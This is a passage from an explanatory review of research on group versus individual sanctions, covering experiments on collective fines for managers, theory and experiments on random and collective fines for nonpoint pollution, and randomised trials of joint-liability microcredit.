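| Minimal compliance | 32 (47.1%) | 39 (70.9%) |
| Violation | 20 (29.4%) | 11 (20.0%) |

When the co-worker also had to pay, managers chose minimal compliance more often, and full compliance and violation less often. Huo and Sooy had predicted the rise in minimal compliance and the fall in full compliance, and both were statistically significant, but the fall in violations was not. They describe the result as a shift from full to minimal compliance with no gain in compliance overall.

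That description is a little too firm. The fall in violations accounts for about 9 of the 24 percentage points that minimal compliance gained. With so few managers, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 25 points in the violation rate to a rise of about 6. Violations fell from 23 to 11 per cent under the larger fine and from 34 to 29 per cent under the smaller one. Concern for the co-worker would produce this pattern, but the fall under the larger fine is a difference between seven violators in one condition and three in the other. Huo and Sooy found no significant interaction between the size of the fine and who paid it.

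### What a yes-or-no measure would miss

The share of managers who stayed within the enforced limit was 71 per cent when only the manager paid the fine and 80 per cent when the co-worker paid too, a difference that could easily be chance. But the share who complied fully was less than half as large under the collective fine. If the experimenters had recorded only whether managers stayed within the enforced limit, they would have concluded that it made little difference who paid, whereas the collective fine would have looked plainly harmful if they had counted only full compliance.

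In *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, a review of 35 articles, Ishwardat and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish following the rules from doing the right thing regardless of the rules. A regulator that aims for ethical behavior but measures compliance could mistake a decline in ethical behavior for success.

The published choices and payoffs imply that investors received an average of 45,900 when only the manager paid the fine and 49,400 when both the manager and the co-worker did. This difference is well within the range of chance, but there is no sign that the collective fine hurt investors, whom the regulation was meant to protect. An investor loses 15,000 when a manager drops from full to minimal compliance and gains 60,000 when a manager moves from violation to minimal compliance, so one deterred violation offsets four such drops.

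Co-workers bore most of the cost of the collective fine, losing an expected 4,200 each on average. Managers earned about 90,000 under both rules, and total earnings per group were almost identical, at 211,000 and 210,100. The collective fine took twice as much from each group caught in an audit, but fewer managers exposed their groups to it. The firm's profit was fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether either penalty reduced productive work.

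### Protecting a colleague as an excuse

Concern for the co-worker does not by itself explain why a threat to the co-worker would make managers less generous to the investor. The co-worker is already safe once the manager pays out 80 per cent, so a manager who added this concern to their other motives would have no reason to stop complying in full.

Huo and Sooy explain the fall with self-concept maintenance theory, which Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008. According to this theory, people want to profit from small acts of dishonesty and still think of themselves as good, so they justify the acts to themselves in ways that protect their self-image. When only the manager can be fined, paying out 80 per cent means taking 15,000 that belongs to the investor. When the co-worker can be fined too, the same payout also protects an innocent colleague, and the manager can focus on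 that to feel decent while keeping the money.

After choosing, managers rated on a seven-point scale how important it had been to consider their own earnings, the co-worker and the investor. When only the manager could be fined, those who gave more weight to the investor or to their own earnings were more likely to choose minimal compliance. When both could be fined, only concern for the co-worker predicted that choice, and each extra point almost doubled the odds. A calculation from the published coefficients suggests that this change in how concern for the co-worker relates to minimal compliance is very unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.002).

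The answers are good evidence that managers thought about their colleagues when a fine could cost those colleagues money, but weaker evidence that they used them as an excuse. A manager who paid out 80 per cent instead of nothing, purely to spare the co-worker, would give the same answers, and the excuse matters only for managers who would otherwise have paid out everything. Concern for the investor was weakly linked to full compliance when only the manager faced the fine (p = 0.09) and not linked to it when both did. But only five managers complied fully when both faced the fine, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show a difference. Managers also answered after they had decided, so some may have come up with their reasons later.

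Another possible explanation is resentment, with managers short-changing the investor to protest against an unjust rule. The questionnaire results do not support this. Managers rated the collective fine about as fair as the individual one, unlike Chapkovski's players, and the ratings did not predict full compliance. A simpler explanation is that a threat to two people may draw more attention to the 80 per cent limit, which managers may then treat as the real rule. Huo and Sooy could test this by adding a condition with a prominent warning about the limit and no penalty for the co-worker.

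### Willingness to take risks

When they registered, participants answered questions about their willingness to take risks. Huo and Sooy report that these answers did not predict managers' choices, and they left the answers out of the main analysis.

The experiment was not a strong test of risk attitudes. Neither full nor minimal compliance carries any risk, so caution cannot explain a choice between them. Violating is not a real gamble under the smaller fine either, because a violator who is audited still ends up with 101,250, more than the 86,250 from minimal compliance. Even the most cautious manager would earn more by violating, yet 35 of the 66 managers who faced this fine chose minimal compliance. They must have had another reason, such as respect for the rule or concern for the investor or co-worker.

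Managers had to weigh a risk only under the larger fine. They could take 86,250 ($5.75 in real money) for certain, or an even chance of 131,250 ($8.75) or 56,250 ($3.75). Fifty-seven managers faced this choice and ten took the gamble. These numbers are too small to detect anything but a large effect of risk attitude.

### What bystanders expected

While managers decided, the co-workers and investors said what they would do in the manager's place. Of these 254 people, 15 per cent said they would comply fully when only the manager would pay, and 23 per cent when both would. Among the real managers, full compliance fell instead, and Huo and Sooy conclude that the public may not foresee how managers react to fines on firms.

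The rise among bystanders was not significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the managers' fall. The bystanders also said what they would do themselves, not what they expected the manager to do. Huo and Sooy treat the two as equivalent because people tend to expect others to act as they would. But people lose nothing by being generous in a hypothetical choice, and these bystanders had a personal interest in the manager behaving well.

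The clearer change in their answers was a fall in violations from 35 to 19 per cent. People asked to imagine a collective fine may therefore overestimate how well it deters, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys and invented scenarios on this subject.

### How strong is the evidence?

The rise in minimal compliance is fairly secure, but the fall in full compliance is less so because Huo and Sooy used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Their p-value of 0.035 becomes 0.07 in a two-tailed test. A simple comparison of the managers who paid out everything, 16 of 68 against 5 of 55, gives about 0.03, or 0.06 with a standard correction for small samples. If two more of the 55 had paid out everything, the uncorrected p-value would have been about 0.13.

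The published estimate also applies only to the smaller fine, because the statistical model lets the effect vary with the size of the fine. Under the smaller fine, full compliance fell from 9 of 38 managers to 1 of 28. Under the larger fine, it fell from 7 of 30 to 4 of 27, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

The total penalty doubled when both people paid, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fining the co-worker from that of a larger total. Huo and Sooy chose this design to keep the manager's own fine constant. If a regulator instead split a fixed total of 75,000 between the manager and co-worker, the manager's average gain from violating would double, from 18,750 to 37,500. Concern for the co-worker would have to offset that increase to keep compliance from falling.

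Managers decided once, anonymously, and learned the outcome only afterwards. Co-workers could not reward, punish or criticise them. The experiment therefore leaves out the peer pressure on which Heckathorn's models depend, and does not show what happens after a colleague has lost money because of a violation. A co-worker with some power over the manager might deter violations better, but would have no financial reason to demand more than 80 per cent for the investor.

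The ties between colleagues were also weak. Managers rated their sense of belonging to the team at 3.85 out of 7, and concern for real workmates could be much stronger. But the co-worker in this game never profited from a violation. Where colleagues do benefit, through bonuses or job security, loyalty to them may encourage violations.

The study later gained a third author. Wilfrid Laurier University's staff profile of Sara Wick lists it as a 2025 paper by Huo, Sooy and Wick, forthcoming in *Behavioral Research in Accounting*.

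### Fining the firm instead of the manager

When real companies are fined, the responsible manager often loses no money personally. An earlier experiment, *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016), tested this arrangement with 480 people recruited online. They read an invented case and chose what to do as either a plant manager with costly pollution controls or a financial manager with bad news about a share offering. Minimal compliance meant, for example, disclosing the news in confusing fine print. The penalty fell on either the manager or the firm.

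| Choice | Penalty on the manager | Penalty on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 40.7% | 39.3% |
| Minimal compliance | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| Violation | 3.7% | 8.8% |

In the earlier experiment, moving the penalty from the manager to the firm barely changed full compliance but more than doubled violations, from about 9 people to 21. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the manager's personal liability could explain the contrast in violations. The firm penalty removed that liability, and concern for the firm did not fully replace it. In the later experiment, the manager paid the same fine whether or not the co-worker also paid.

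Sooy also varied whether a settlement required an admission of fault. All 123 participants who faced a personal penalty with an admission complied at least partly, and 49 per cent complied fully. Among those who faced a personal penalty without an admission, 92 per cent complied at least partly and 32 per cent complied fully. An individual sanction can thus publicly identify the person responsible as well as take their money. The choices were hypothetical, however, and did not affect anyone's pay.

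Krishnan and Park (2025), in *Culpable Auditors*, found that US regulators mostly suspend auditors who are at fault. Fines on them are less common and generally smaller than those on their firms. The auditors' property dealings before and after enforcement looked much like those of their peers, which suggests that the penalties did not cause marked financial distress.

According to *Profitable Misconduct* (2026), firms' pay contracts with their managers also often undermine enforcement, whether it is aimed at the company or the managers. Penalty discounts for companies that report themselves or run compliance programmes can even increase harm, by making misconduct more profitable. The managers in Huo and Sooy's study had no such pay contract, so they bore any fine themselves.

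Fining only the manager may not spare everyone else either. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 cases of financial misconduct and found that firms lost an average of 38 per cent of their market value when the news came out. Expected legal penalties made up about 9 per cent of that loss, and damaged reputation about two-thirds. If publicity causes most of the loss, an individual sanction may also harm the manager's colleagues, and the manager may have the same excuse for doing only the minimum.

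## Fines when only the group's total can be observed

The auditors in Huo and Sooy's experiment could see exactly what each manager had paid out. A regulator who samples a lake's water can measure how much fertiliser has washed into it, but usually cannot tell which farms it came from. Economists call this nonpoint source pollution. An employer has a similar difficulty when several people produce a joint result.

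When only the group's total can be observed, individual sanctions are impossible or too expensive to be worthwhile. The enforcer can still penalise everyone when the total misses a target, penalise one member chosen at random, or charge everyone an amount that rises with the total. Segerson (2022) reviews research on these schemes in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* and finds that they can be effective, depending on their design and on how group members interact.

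### Why dividing the output cannot stop slacking

Suppose four business partners produce output worth 400 when all of them work hard, and share it equally. A partner who slacks saves effort worth 60 but lowers the output by 80, so the group as a whole loses. But the slacker's own share falls by only 20, so the slacker gains 40.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström proved that no rule that always divides the whole output among the members solves this problem. Since nobody knows who slacked, a fall in output from 400 to 320 has to cost each of the four partners at least 60 to deter them all from slacking. Together they must lose at least 240, but output has fallen by only 80. At least 160 more therefore has to leave the team, which such a rule does not allow.

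The theorem concerns members who can vary their effort by small amounts. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs a member as much as it adds to output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) proves step by step that total pay must therefore fall by about n times the lost output to deter each of n members from reducing effort, whereas a rule that shares out all output can lower total pay only by the lost output.

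A group penalty works if the money can leave the group. If each partner receives 100 when output reaches 400 and nothing when it falls short, slacking saves a partner 60 and costs him 100. But Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that if output turns out to be only 320, all the partners would rather cancel the contract and share the money. They could promise the money to an outsider, such as a regulator who collects fines. The outsider would then insist on the contract, but would also profit from a shortfall and might try to cause one.

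### Taxes and fines on total pollution

In 1988 Kathleen Segerson applied this reasoning to pollution, as Georg Meran and Ulrich Schwalbe had done independently a year earlier. One resulting policy is an ambient tax, which depends on the total pollution in a lake or river. Suppose ten farms pollute a lake and each unit of pollution does damage worth 50. If every farm pays 50 for every unit in the lake, whoever caused it, a farm that prevents one unit saves 50 regardless of what the others do. Each farm will therefore prevent every unit it can for less than 50, which is the efficient outcome.

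The regulator collects 500 for each unit of pollution under this tax, ten times the damage. It can avoid such large payments by taxing only pollution above the efficient total, so that nobody pays if the group stays within that total.

Another policy is to fine every farm a fixed amount when total pollution exceeds a limit. A large enough fine makes it worthwhile for each farm to comply if the others do. But like other group fines, it can also leave a group stuck with nobody complying. Even a group that stays within the limit may do so inefficiently, with some farms making most of the pollution cuts and others very few.

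Fishing authorities use this kind of penalty when they close a fishery for the rest of the season because the fleet has exceeded its quota. The Hawaiian swordfish fleet, for example, has a joint limit on the number of sea turtles its boats catch by accident. The penalty is lost production, as in the office game. The quota can also distort work before the closure, because boats race to fish while they still can. Segerson cites a study of North Pacific trawlers in which owners had stronger incentives to manage their catch when cooperatives held separate quotas than when the whole fleet shared one.

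### Why a lottery needs members who dislike risk

Anastasios Xepapadeas proposed two further schemes in 1991. Both pay firms a subsidy for reducing pollution and impose fines if the total reduction falls short. One scheme fines all the firms, while the other fines one firm chosen at random and gives the money to the rest. The random fine seemed to offer a way around Holmström's theorem, since every firm risks being fined but the money stays in the group.

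Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren (1992) showed in *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms* that the lottery does not work for risk-neutral firms. In the example of the four partners, if one slacks and output falls to 320, the lottery picks one partner to pay 200, and the other three share 520, or about 173 each. A partner's average income is then 80, the same as with an equal division of 320. Raising the fine does not change this average, because the other three receive whatever the loser pays. Slacking still costs a partner 20 on average and saves 60.

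Risk-averse partners, however, value the lottery at less than its average. A partner who works earns 100 for certain, while one who slacks saves 60 and enters the lottery. Anyone who values the lottery at less than 40 will therefore work. Herriges and his co-authors found that Xepapadeas's scheme can succeed if firms are sufficiently risk-averse, and Rasmusen had already proved this for teams. The scheme works for any degree of risk aversion if the penalty is large enough, and for any penalty if risk aversion is strong enough.

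Rasmusen called the lottery above a "scapegoat" contract, because it punishes a single member. He also found a stronger one, the "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one lucky member. Three partners would pay 200 each and the fourth would receive 920. The average is again 80, but the risk is much greater. Under a standard formula for risk aversion, a mildly cautious partner would value the scapegoat lottery at 51 and slack, but would value the massacre lottery at −74 and work. Rasmusen proved that if any contract that keeps the money in the team can produce efficient effort, the massacre contract can.

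The effect reverses if members enjoy risk. A risk-seeking partner values either lottery at more than 80, so both lotteries make slacking more attractive than a plain equal division would, and larger penalties make it more attractive still.

In Rasmusen's model, nobody suffers the penalty if everyone works, because output depends only on effort. But bad weather can push a lake over its limit even when every farm has done its part. A massacre contract would then punish more innocent people than a scapegoat contract, and Rasmusen accepts that the massacre contract's advantage might disappear.

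In 1993, Alexander Kritikos suggested a simpler solution, keeping the lottery but not giving the fine to the other firms. The money then leaves the group, and the lottery can deter risk-neutral firms too.

Whether a random fine deters as much as a collective one depends on the size of the random fine. Ali and Rio (2009), in *Deterrence vs. efficiency to regulate nonpoint source pollution*, conclude that the collective fine deters more, but they set both fines at the same amount per person, so a member is less likely to pay under the random fine and pays no more if chosen. They also recommend random fines when few members violate the rule, because fewer innocent people pay. In their equations, however, fining two members in ten at random does a fifth of the good and a fifth of the harm of fining all ten. The random fine is therefore better only when the collective fine does more harm than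 good, and in that case fining nobody would be better than either.

### A game with two firms

In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) compared the two fines in an experiment where the average penalty was the same for both. Each player ran a firm with a basic profit of 34 and could cut its pollution by 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, at a cost of 0, 20, 60 or 120. The regulator wanted a total cut of 4 units from the two firms and paid a subsidy of 50 per unit cut.

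If the firms reached the target, they shared the subsidy equally. With 2 units each, a firm earned 34 − 60 + 100 = 74. If they missed the target, the collective scheme deducted a fine of 34 from the subsidy before dividing it. Under the random scheme, one firm drawn by lot paid the fine of 34 and received no subsidy, while the other received the whole subsidy. Following Kritikos, the experimenters did not give the money from the fine to the other firm.

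A firm whose partner cut 2 units had these options:

| Own cut | Earnings, collective fine | Earnings, random fine | Average, random fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 1 unit | 72 | −20 or 164 | 72 |
| 0 units | 67 | 0 or 134 | 67 |

Under the collective fine, a firm that cuts 1 unit loses 2 for certain. Under the random fine, it exchanges a certain 74 for an equal chance of −20 or 164, which averages 72. A risk-neutral firm regards the two schemes as identical and complies under both. A risk-averse firm has a stronger reason to comply under the random fine, because violating brings a large risk as well as a slightly lower average. But that average is only 2 below the reward for compliance, so even a mild taste for risk is enough to make a firm violate.

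The experimenters told participants that payments could not be negative. If they enforced this by raising a result of −20 to zero, the gamble would average 82 rather than 72, and even a risk-neutral player would do better by violating under the random fine.

### The risk that the partner will not comply

The comparison above assumes that the partner cuts 2 units. If the partner cuts only 1, a firm that cuts 2 earns 32 under the collective fine, while a firm that cuts 1 earns 47. Two firms that each cut 1 unit are therefore also in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its choice alone. They each earn 47 instead of 74.

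A player who complies gains 2 if the partner also complies and loses 15 if the partner cuts 1. A player therefore gains on average by complying only if they are at least 88 per cent confident that the partner will comply. That is a high level of confidence for two people who cannot talk to each other.

Risk aversion makes the collective fine slightly less effective here because complying is the riskier choice. Complying yields either 74 or 32, while cutting 1 unit yields either 72 or 47. By the same standard formula as before, a cautious player who would swap the gamble between −20 and 164 for a certain 35 needs to be 91 per cent confident before complying under the collective fine, but only 69 per cent under the random fine.

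The random fine has a drawback if this player does not trust the partner. The player's best alternative to compliance is then to cut nothing, which avoids the risk of paying for both a cut and the fine. Under the collective fine, the same player would still cut 1 unit. A random fine could therefore lead cautious players either to comply fully or to cut nothing.

### Coffee-mill managers and students

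At a one-day industry seminar, Alpízar and colleagues recruited 32 managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which use river water to peel and wash the fruit. The managers formed 16 pairs, and students at the University of Costa Rica formed another 21. They all played at least five rounds under the collective fine, then switched partners and played at least five under the random fine. A second sample of 16 student pairs played under the random fine first.

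The share of rounds in which both firms cut exactly 2 units was:

| Participants | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 25% (collective) | 60% (random) |
| Students, first sample | 35% (collective) | 47% (random) |
| Students, second sample | 36% (random) | 59% (collective) |

The managers seem to have done far better under the random fine, but everybody did better in the second game, including the students whose second game used the collective fine. Depending on the round, 13 to 38 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome in the first game and 33 to 69 per cent in the second. Alpízar and colleagues conclude that practice explains the improvement and that the two fines work equally well. They consider the success rate low compared with the prediction that everyone would reach the efficient outcome, although the theory also allows for the poorer equilibrium.

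Their main test of this conclusion contains a mistake. It compares students who started with the collective fine with students who started with the random fine, and gives a difference of exactly zero because the table behind it repeats the first sample's results in the second sample's column. The round-by-round results show 29 efficient outcomes out of 80 for the second sample, not the 37 out of 105 used in the test. The corrected figures for the two samples are still close, with a p-value of about 0.97.

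However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. If the rounds are treated as independent, the results for the first game are compatible with a gap of about 14 percentage points in either direction. The true uncertainty is greater because each pair played together throughout a game, so the rounds were not independent. In the second game, students reached the efficient outcome 12 percentage points more often under the collective fine than under the random one, but the overall difference in their choices was not significant (p = 0.09).

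### Managers erred in both directions

Students who missed the efficient outcome mostly did too little. Their pairs fell short of the target in about 45 per cent of rounds, and did too much or split the work very unevenly in 11 per cent. Over both games, managers did too much or split the work unevenly in 29 per cent of rounds and fell short in 28 per cent. According to the paper's abstract, managers tended to do too much, but this tendency appears mainly in their first game and in comparison with the students.

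Exceeding the target wasted resources in this game, because each extra unit cost a firm 60 and earned the two firms a combined subsidy of only 50. A regulator that wants to protect a river might still be happy with managers who do too much.

The managers and students also reacted differently to a random fine. Every manager who paid one made larger cuts afterwards, and two-thirds of them cut exactly 2 units in every remaining round. About half of the fined students increased their cuts, often for only one round and by too little. These results come from few managers, whose pairs missed the target only 18 times in the random game.

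Alpízar and colleagues suggest that managers may be more risk-averse than students or better at learning from a fine, but they did not measure risk attitude, so they cannot test the first idea. Another possible explanation is that the students had less money at stake. A manager received a dollar for every 12 units earned and a student a dollar for every 120, because their incomes outside the experiment were so different. With a compliant partner, cutting 2 units instead of 1 was therefore worth about 17 cents to a manager and less than 2 cents to a student, so the students had little reason to think carefully about the choice.

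With only two firms, players could also work out from their earnings what their partner had done, although the regulator could not observe individual firms. This probably made cooperation easier than it would be in a real case of nonpoint pollution, such as a valley with fifty farms, where a farmer would learn only that somebody had done too little.

### Random fines and measured risk attitudes

Eva Camacho-Cuena and Till Requate, one of the experimenters in Costa Rica, later tested the role of risk directly. They compared a collective fine, a random fine and a tax-subsidy scheme, in which every participant pays a tax if the group cuts too little and receives a subsidy if it cuts more than required. If a group of n missed its target, the collective scheme fined every member f and the random scheme fined one member n times f, so the average fine was the same. They also measured participants'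 attitudes to risk and invited some people who had already taken part in a similar experiment.

The working paper *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* (Camacho Cuena and Requate, 2004) reports that participants cut pollution too little under both the collective and the random fine, and that experienced participants cut even less. Among risk-averse participants, the random fine did better than the collective fine, as the theory predicts.

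In the published version, *The regulation of non-point source pollution and risk preferences* (Camacho-Cuena and Requate, 2012), risk attitudes made no difference to how well the collective fine worked, but the random fine worked less well when risk seekers were present. This is compatible with the earlier statement, which compares the two fines for one type of person rather than comparing types of people under each fine. Both imply that the choice between the fines matters more when the enforcer knows something about the group's attitude to risk.

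The lack of an effect under the collective fine also fits the calculation for the two firms. Uncertainty about other members gives risk-averse people some reason to comply less, but in that calculation it raised the confidence a player needed to comply only from 88 to 91 per cent, a difference an experiment would have trouble detecting.

In Pushkarskaya's *Nonpoint Pollution Control Schemes* (2006), up to 35 per cent of new participants and up to 50 per cent of experienced ones made no cuts under the fines, compared with fewer than 10 per cent under the tax-subsidy scheme. But under the tax-subsidy scheme, 20 per cent of new and 35 per cent of experienced participants cut more than they should have.

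Pushkarskaya suggests that some people care about earning more than the others in their group. A collective fine costs everybody the same, so a member who cuts less than the others always ends up ahead of them. In the game with two firms, a player who cuts 1 unit while the partner cuts 2 sacrifices only 2 in earnings, but finishes with 72 against the partner's 32. As competitive players try to cut less than one another, members who care only about their own earnings stop expecting the group to reach the target and give up as well. This hypothesis would explain why results got worse with practice, but Pushkarskaya did not test it.

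In Costa Rica, by contrast, practice improved results. One difference is that those players changed partners between games, so a pair that had failed did not have to continue together. It is still uncertain from the two sets of results whether a group fine becomes more or less effective as people get used to it.

### Taxes and monitoring as alternatives

An enforcer who cannot observe pollution may be able to observe something that causes it, such as how much fertiliser each farmer buys. Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, compared a tax on such inputs with an ambient tax, a group fine, an ambient tax combined with a subsidy, and no regulation. In their experiment, the pollution also harmed the polluters.

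The input tax and the ambient tax were both very efficient and reliable, and the group fine was fairly efficient and reliable. All three left people better off than no regulation did. The input tax is the closest of the three to an individual sanction, since each polluter pays according to their own behaviour. It did better than the group fine, but so did the ambient tax, which is also a collective penalty. The group fine therefore seems to be weaker partly because it is all or nothing, and not only because it makes people pay for what others do.

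The combined tax and subsidy left people worse off than no regulation, and its effects were very unreliable. Segerson explains that if a subsidy pays every member for each further reduction in the group's total, members can raise their joint earnings by agreeing to cut far more than is efficient. Communication makes this collusion easier, although it also helps groups coordinate under penalties that don't reward collusion. Across the experiments in Segerson's review, proportional taxes tended to do better than fixed penalties or rewards.

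In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) ran a similar comparison for teams at work. Their schemes included simple revenue sharing, bonuses for reaching a group target, competition between teams, and monitoring of individual workers. Rewarding a team for outperforming another worked better than group targets. Monitoring could produce high effort, but only if the probability of a check was high, which made it expensive.

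The result on monitoring helps in choosing between individual and group sanctions because it shows what individual sanctions cost. An employer who can afford only occasional checks may do better with a scheme based on the team's output. Competition between teams avoids fixed targets but requires at least two teams doing comparable work.

Nalbantian and Schotter also found that a group's performance depended on its experience under the previous scheme. A firm that introduces a group penalty after years of conflict may therefore get a different result from one that introduces the same penalty in a team with a good record.

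### Gold miners and stricter targets

An experiment in Colombia shows how strong this effect of past experience can be. Rodriguez, Pfaff and Velez (2019), in *Graduated stringency within collective incentives for group environmental compliance*, worked with 640 adults from gold-mining communities near the Pacific coast. They used a reward that the whole group lost if it missed its target, rather than a fine, because most of the miners were poor and penalties might cause unrest.

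Players in groups of five each chose to use between zero and three pumps. Pumps raise a miner's income but damage rivers and forests. In the game, a player earned 1 without pumps and 2 more for each pump. Every member received another 7 if the group's total number of pumps was no higher than the target, which was 10, 5 or 0.

A miner who uses three pumps earns 7 when the group misses its target. With a target of 10, a miner who uses two pumps earns 12 if the group succeeds. With a target of 5, a miner who uses one pump earns 10 if the group succeeds. With a target of zero, a miner earns only 8 if the group succeeds, and the group loses the reward if anyone uses even one pump.

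| Target | Groups that complied when it came first | Groups that complied after an easier target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pumps | 76–86% | – |
| 5 pumps | 65% | 67% |
| No pumps | 15–20% | 56% |

The percentages are averages over five rounds. Practice with an easier target made little difference to compliance with the middle target, but about tripled compliance with the strictest one. Groups that started with the strictest target and kept it did not improve, so practice alone does not explain the gain. Early failure also seems to have reduced later compliance somewhat. When the target was relaxed to 10 pumps, 76 per cent of the groups that had started with a target of zero complied, compared with 92 per cent of those that had started with 5.

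The strictest target reverses the usual link between caution and compliance, because violating the norm may be the safe choice when the risk lies in what colleagues will do. A miner who uses three pumps earns a certain 7, whereas one who uses none earns 8 if all four colleagues also use none and 1 otherwise. Using none earns more on average only if the chance that all four comply is above 86 per cent, which requires about 96 per cent confidence in each of them. A risk-averse miner would need even more confidence.

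Compliance also cost more mining income than necessary. When groups began with a target of 10 pumps, 86 per cent complied in one treatment, but only 31 per cent used exactly 10. The other compliers used fewer, and each pump they left unused below the target reduced their own income by 2 and earned the group nothing. Some miners may have used fewer pumps in case their colleagues used too many. As with Huo and Sooy's managers, a yes-or-no measure of compliance would not distinguish those who met the target exactly from those who went further than required.

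A fine of 7 for missing the target would create the same differences in earnings as the lost reward, but people may respond to the two differently. Segerson cites experiments suggesting that people coordinate more easily to avoid a loss than to pursue a gain. If so, group fines could do somewhat better than the Colombian results suggest, provided those who have to pay accept them.

### Do risk seekers respond more to certainty or to size?

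An enforcer can strengthen a penalty by making it more likely or larger. In Becker's model of crime, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the fine only if the offender is risk-neutral. The table shows the certain loss that each kind of agent would consider as bad as the penalty, calculated with the same standard formula and a moderate liking for or dislike of risk.

| Penalty | Risk-seeking | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
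|---|---|---|---|
| 20, with a one-in-two chance | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 20, for certain | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40, with a one-in-two chance | 16 | 20 | 24 |

Doubling the probability of a fine deters the risk-seeking agent more than doubling its size does, and the reverse is true for the risk-averse agent. If a violation is worth 18 to each agent, a certain fine of 20 stops the risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents, but a 50% chance of a fine of 40 does not stop the risk-seeking agent.

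Replacing a collective fine with a random one of the same average size makes the fine larger but less certain. Camacho-Cuena and Requate found that risk seekers make the random fine less effective but not the collective one, which is evidence that certainty matters more to risk seekers than size. This does not fit well with the office game, where risk seekers met more deadlines than cautious players even though the manager checked at random.

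Duersch and Servátka (2007), in *Risky Punishment and Reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found no such sensitivity to risk. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma and could then punish or reward one another, with certain effects in one version and effects that depended on chance in the other. People behaved the same way in both. However, these punishments came from the other player, and people may respond to a partner's anger whether or not it costs them money. A more direct test would have an enforcer double the chance of a fine for some groups and the size of the fine for others, and would then compare how much the risk seekers in each improved.

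## Loans for which a whole group is liable

Microcredit lenders, who make small loans to people with little collateral, have used group sanctions on a large scale outside the laboratory. The norm is to repay on time. Under joint liability, also called group liability, borrowers who have repaid their own loans must cover another member's missed payments or risk losing access to credit. Under individual liability, each borrower is responsible only for their own loan.

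The best-known lender of this kind is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, describes how it lent to people in groups of about five. Two members borrowed first, two more could apply if the first two repaid, and the fifth member borrowed last. If any member fell behind on repayments, the whole group risked losing access to credit. The bank recovered 98 per cent of its loans, while conventional lenders in Bangladesh recovered 30 to 40 per cent.

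### How the contract is meant to work

Joint liability first affects who joins a group. *The economics of lending with joint liability* (Ghatak and Guinnane, 1999) shows why borrowers should end up with partners about as risky as themselves. Suppose that a safe borrower's project succeeds nine times in ten and a risky borrower's six times in ten, and that anyone who succeeds must pay 50 if their partner fails. Having a safe partner instead of a risky one saves a safe borrower 13.5 on average, but saves a risky borrower only 9, because risky borrowers are less often able to pay for a partner. A risky borrower therefore cannot offer a safe one enough to make up for the extra risk.

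Varian finds that lending to group members in turn strengthens this screening. In his model, a loan officer interviews one member at random and rejects the whole group if that person is a bad risk. A bad risk can offer the others a share of the loan to let him in. If everyone borrows at once, good borrowers refuse this offer only if their projects more than double the money. If members borrow in turn and a failure stops later loans, four good borrowers will refuse a bad fifth as long as their projects return over a third more than they cost.

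Once they have their loans, members have a reason to monitor and pressure one another, as in Heckathorn's models, but also to help one another. Varian shows that a lender gains more from a member who lowers a colleague's cost of diligence by a dollar than from one who raises the cost of slacking by a dollar, because the lower cost of diligence also makes the loan more attractive. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, credits peer monitoring with much of Grameen's success, but points out that it shifts risk from the bank to the co-signer, who is less able to bear it.

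### Removing group liability from existing centres

Lenders choose contracts to suit their customers, so comparing one lender's repayment rate with another's cannot isolate the effect of joint liability. *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two randomised trials with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. The first covered all 169 of the bank's lending centres on the island of Leyte. A centre typically began with 15 to 30 women from one community who ran small businesses and repaid their loans at a weekly meeting. The members of each group of five were liable for one another's loans, and the whole centre was liable if the group failed to pay.

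Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank converted 80 randomly chosen centres to individual liability and left the other 89 unchanged. Researchers often saw members clap at the announcement. The weekly meetings continued. Giné and Karlan followed the centres until May 2007, 34 months after the first conversions.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of removing group liability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the loan overdue at the end of its term | 0.2% | −0.1 points (not significant) |
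| Loans with at least one missed weekly payment | 43% | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Loans with anything overdue 30 days later | 3.1% | +1.1 points (not significant) |
| Loan size, in pesos | 6,844 | −925 |
| Active borrowers per centre | 15.4 | +2.8 |
| New borrowers per centre, every three months | 2.5 | +0.8 |

The first four rows cover women who were already borrowing when the trial began. The estimate for the share of money overdue is precise enough to rule out a large increase. For the share of loans with anything overdue after 30 days, Giné and Karlan report a fall of 1.1 points in their text, but their table shows a rise of 1.1, with a margin of error of about 2.2. If the table is right, the rate could have doubled, although the sums involved were tiny.

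Smaller loans are easier to repay, so the fall in loan size might have hidden a rise in default. Giné and Karlan therefore looked separately at 2,985 loans that the bank had issued before the conversion date and that fell due after it, and again found no significant change in default. Peers had already screened these borrowers, so the threat of paying for one another seems to have added little to repayment beyond the effect of screening.

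Monitoring did weaken in converted centres, where members were worse at recalling how many payments their colleagues had missed and new members were also worse at predicting who would miss one. Converted centres imposed about a fifth less in penalties for lateness, absence and missed payments, though the evidence for this is weak. Members forced out fewer of their colleagues, while the bank's credit officers forced out more members. Even so, the officers' diaries for one week in January 2006 showed no significant increase in time spent on converted centres.

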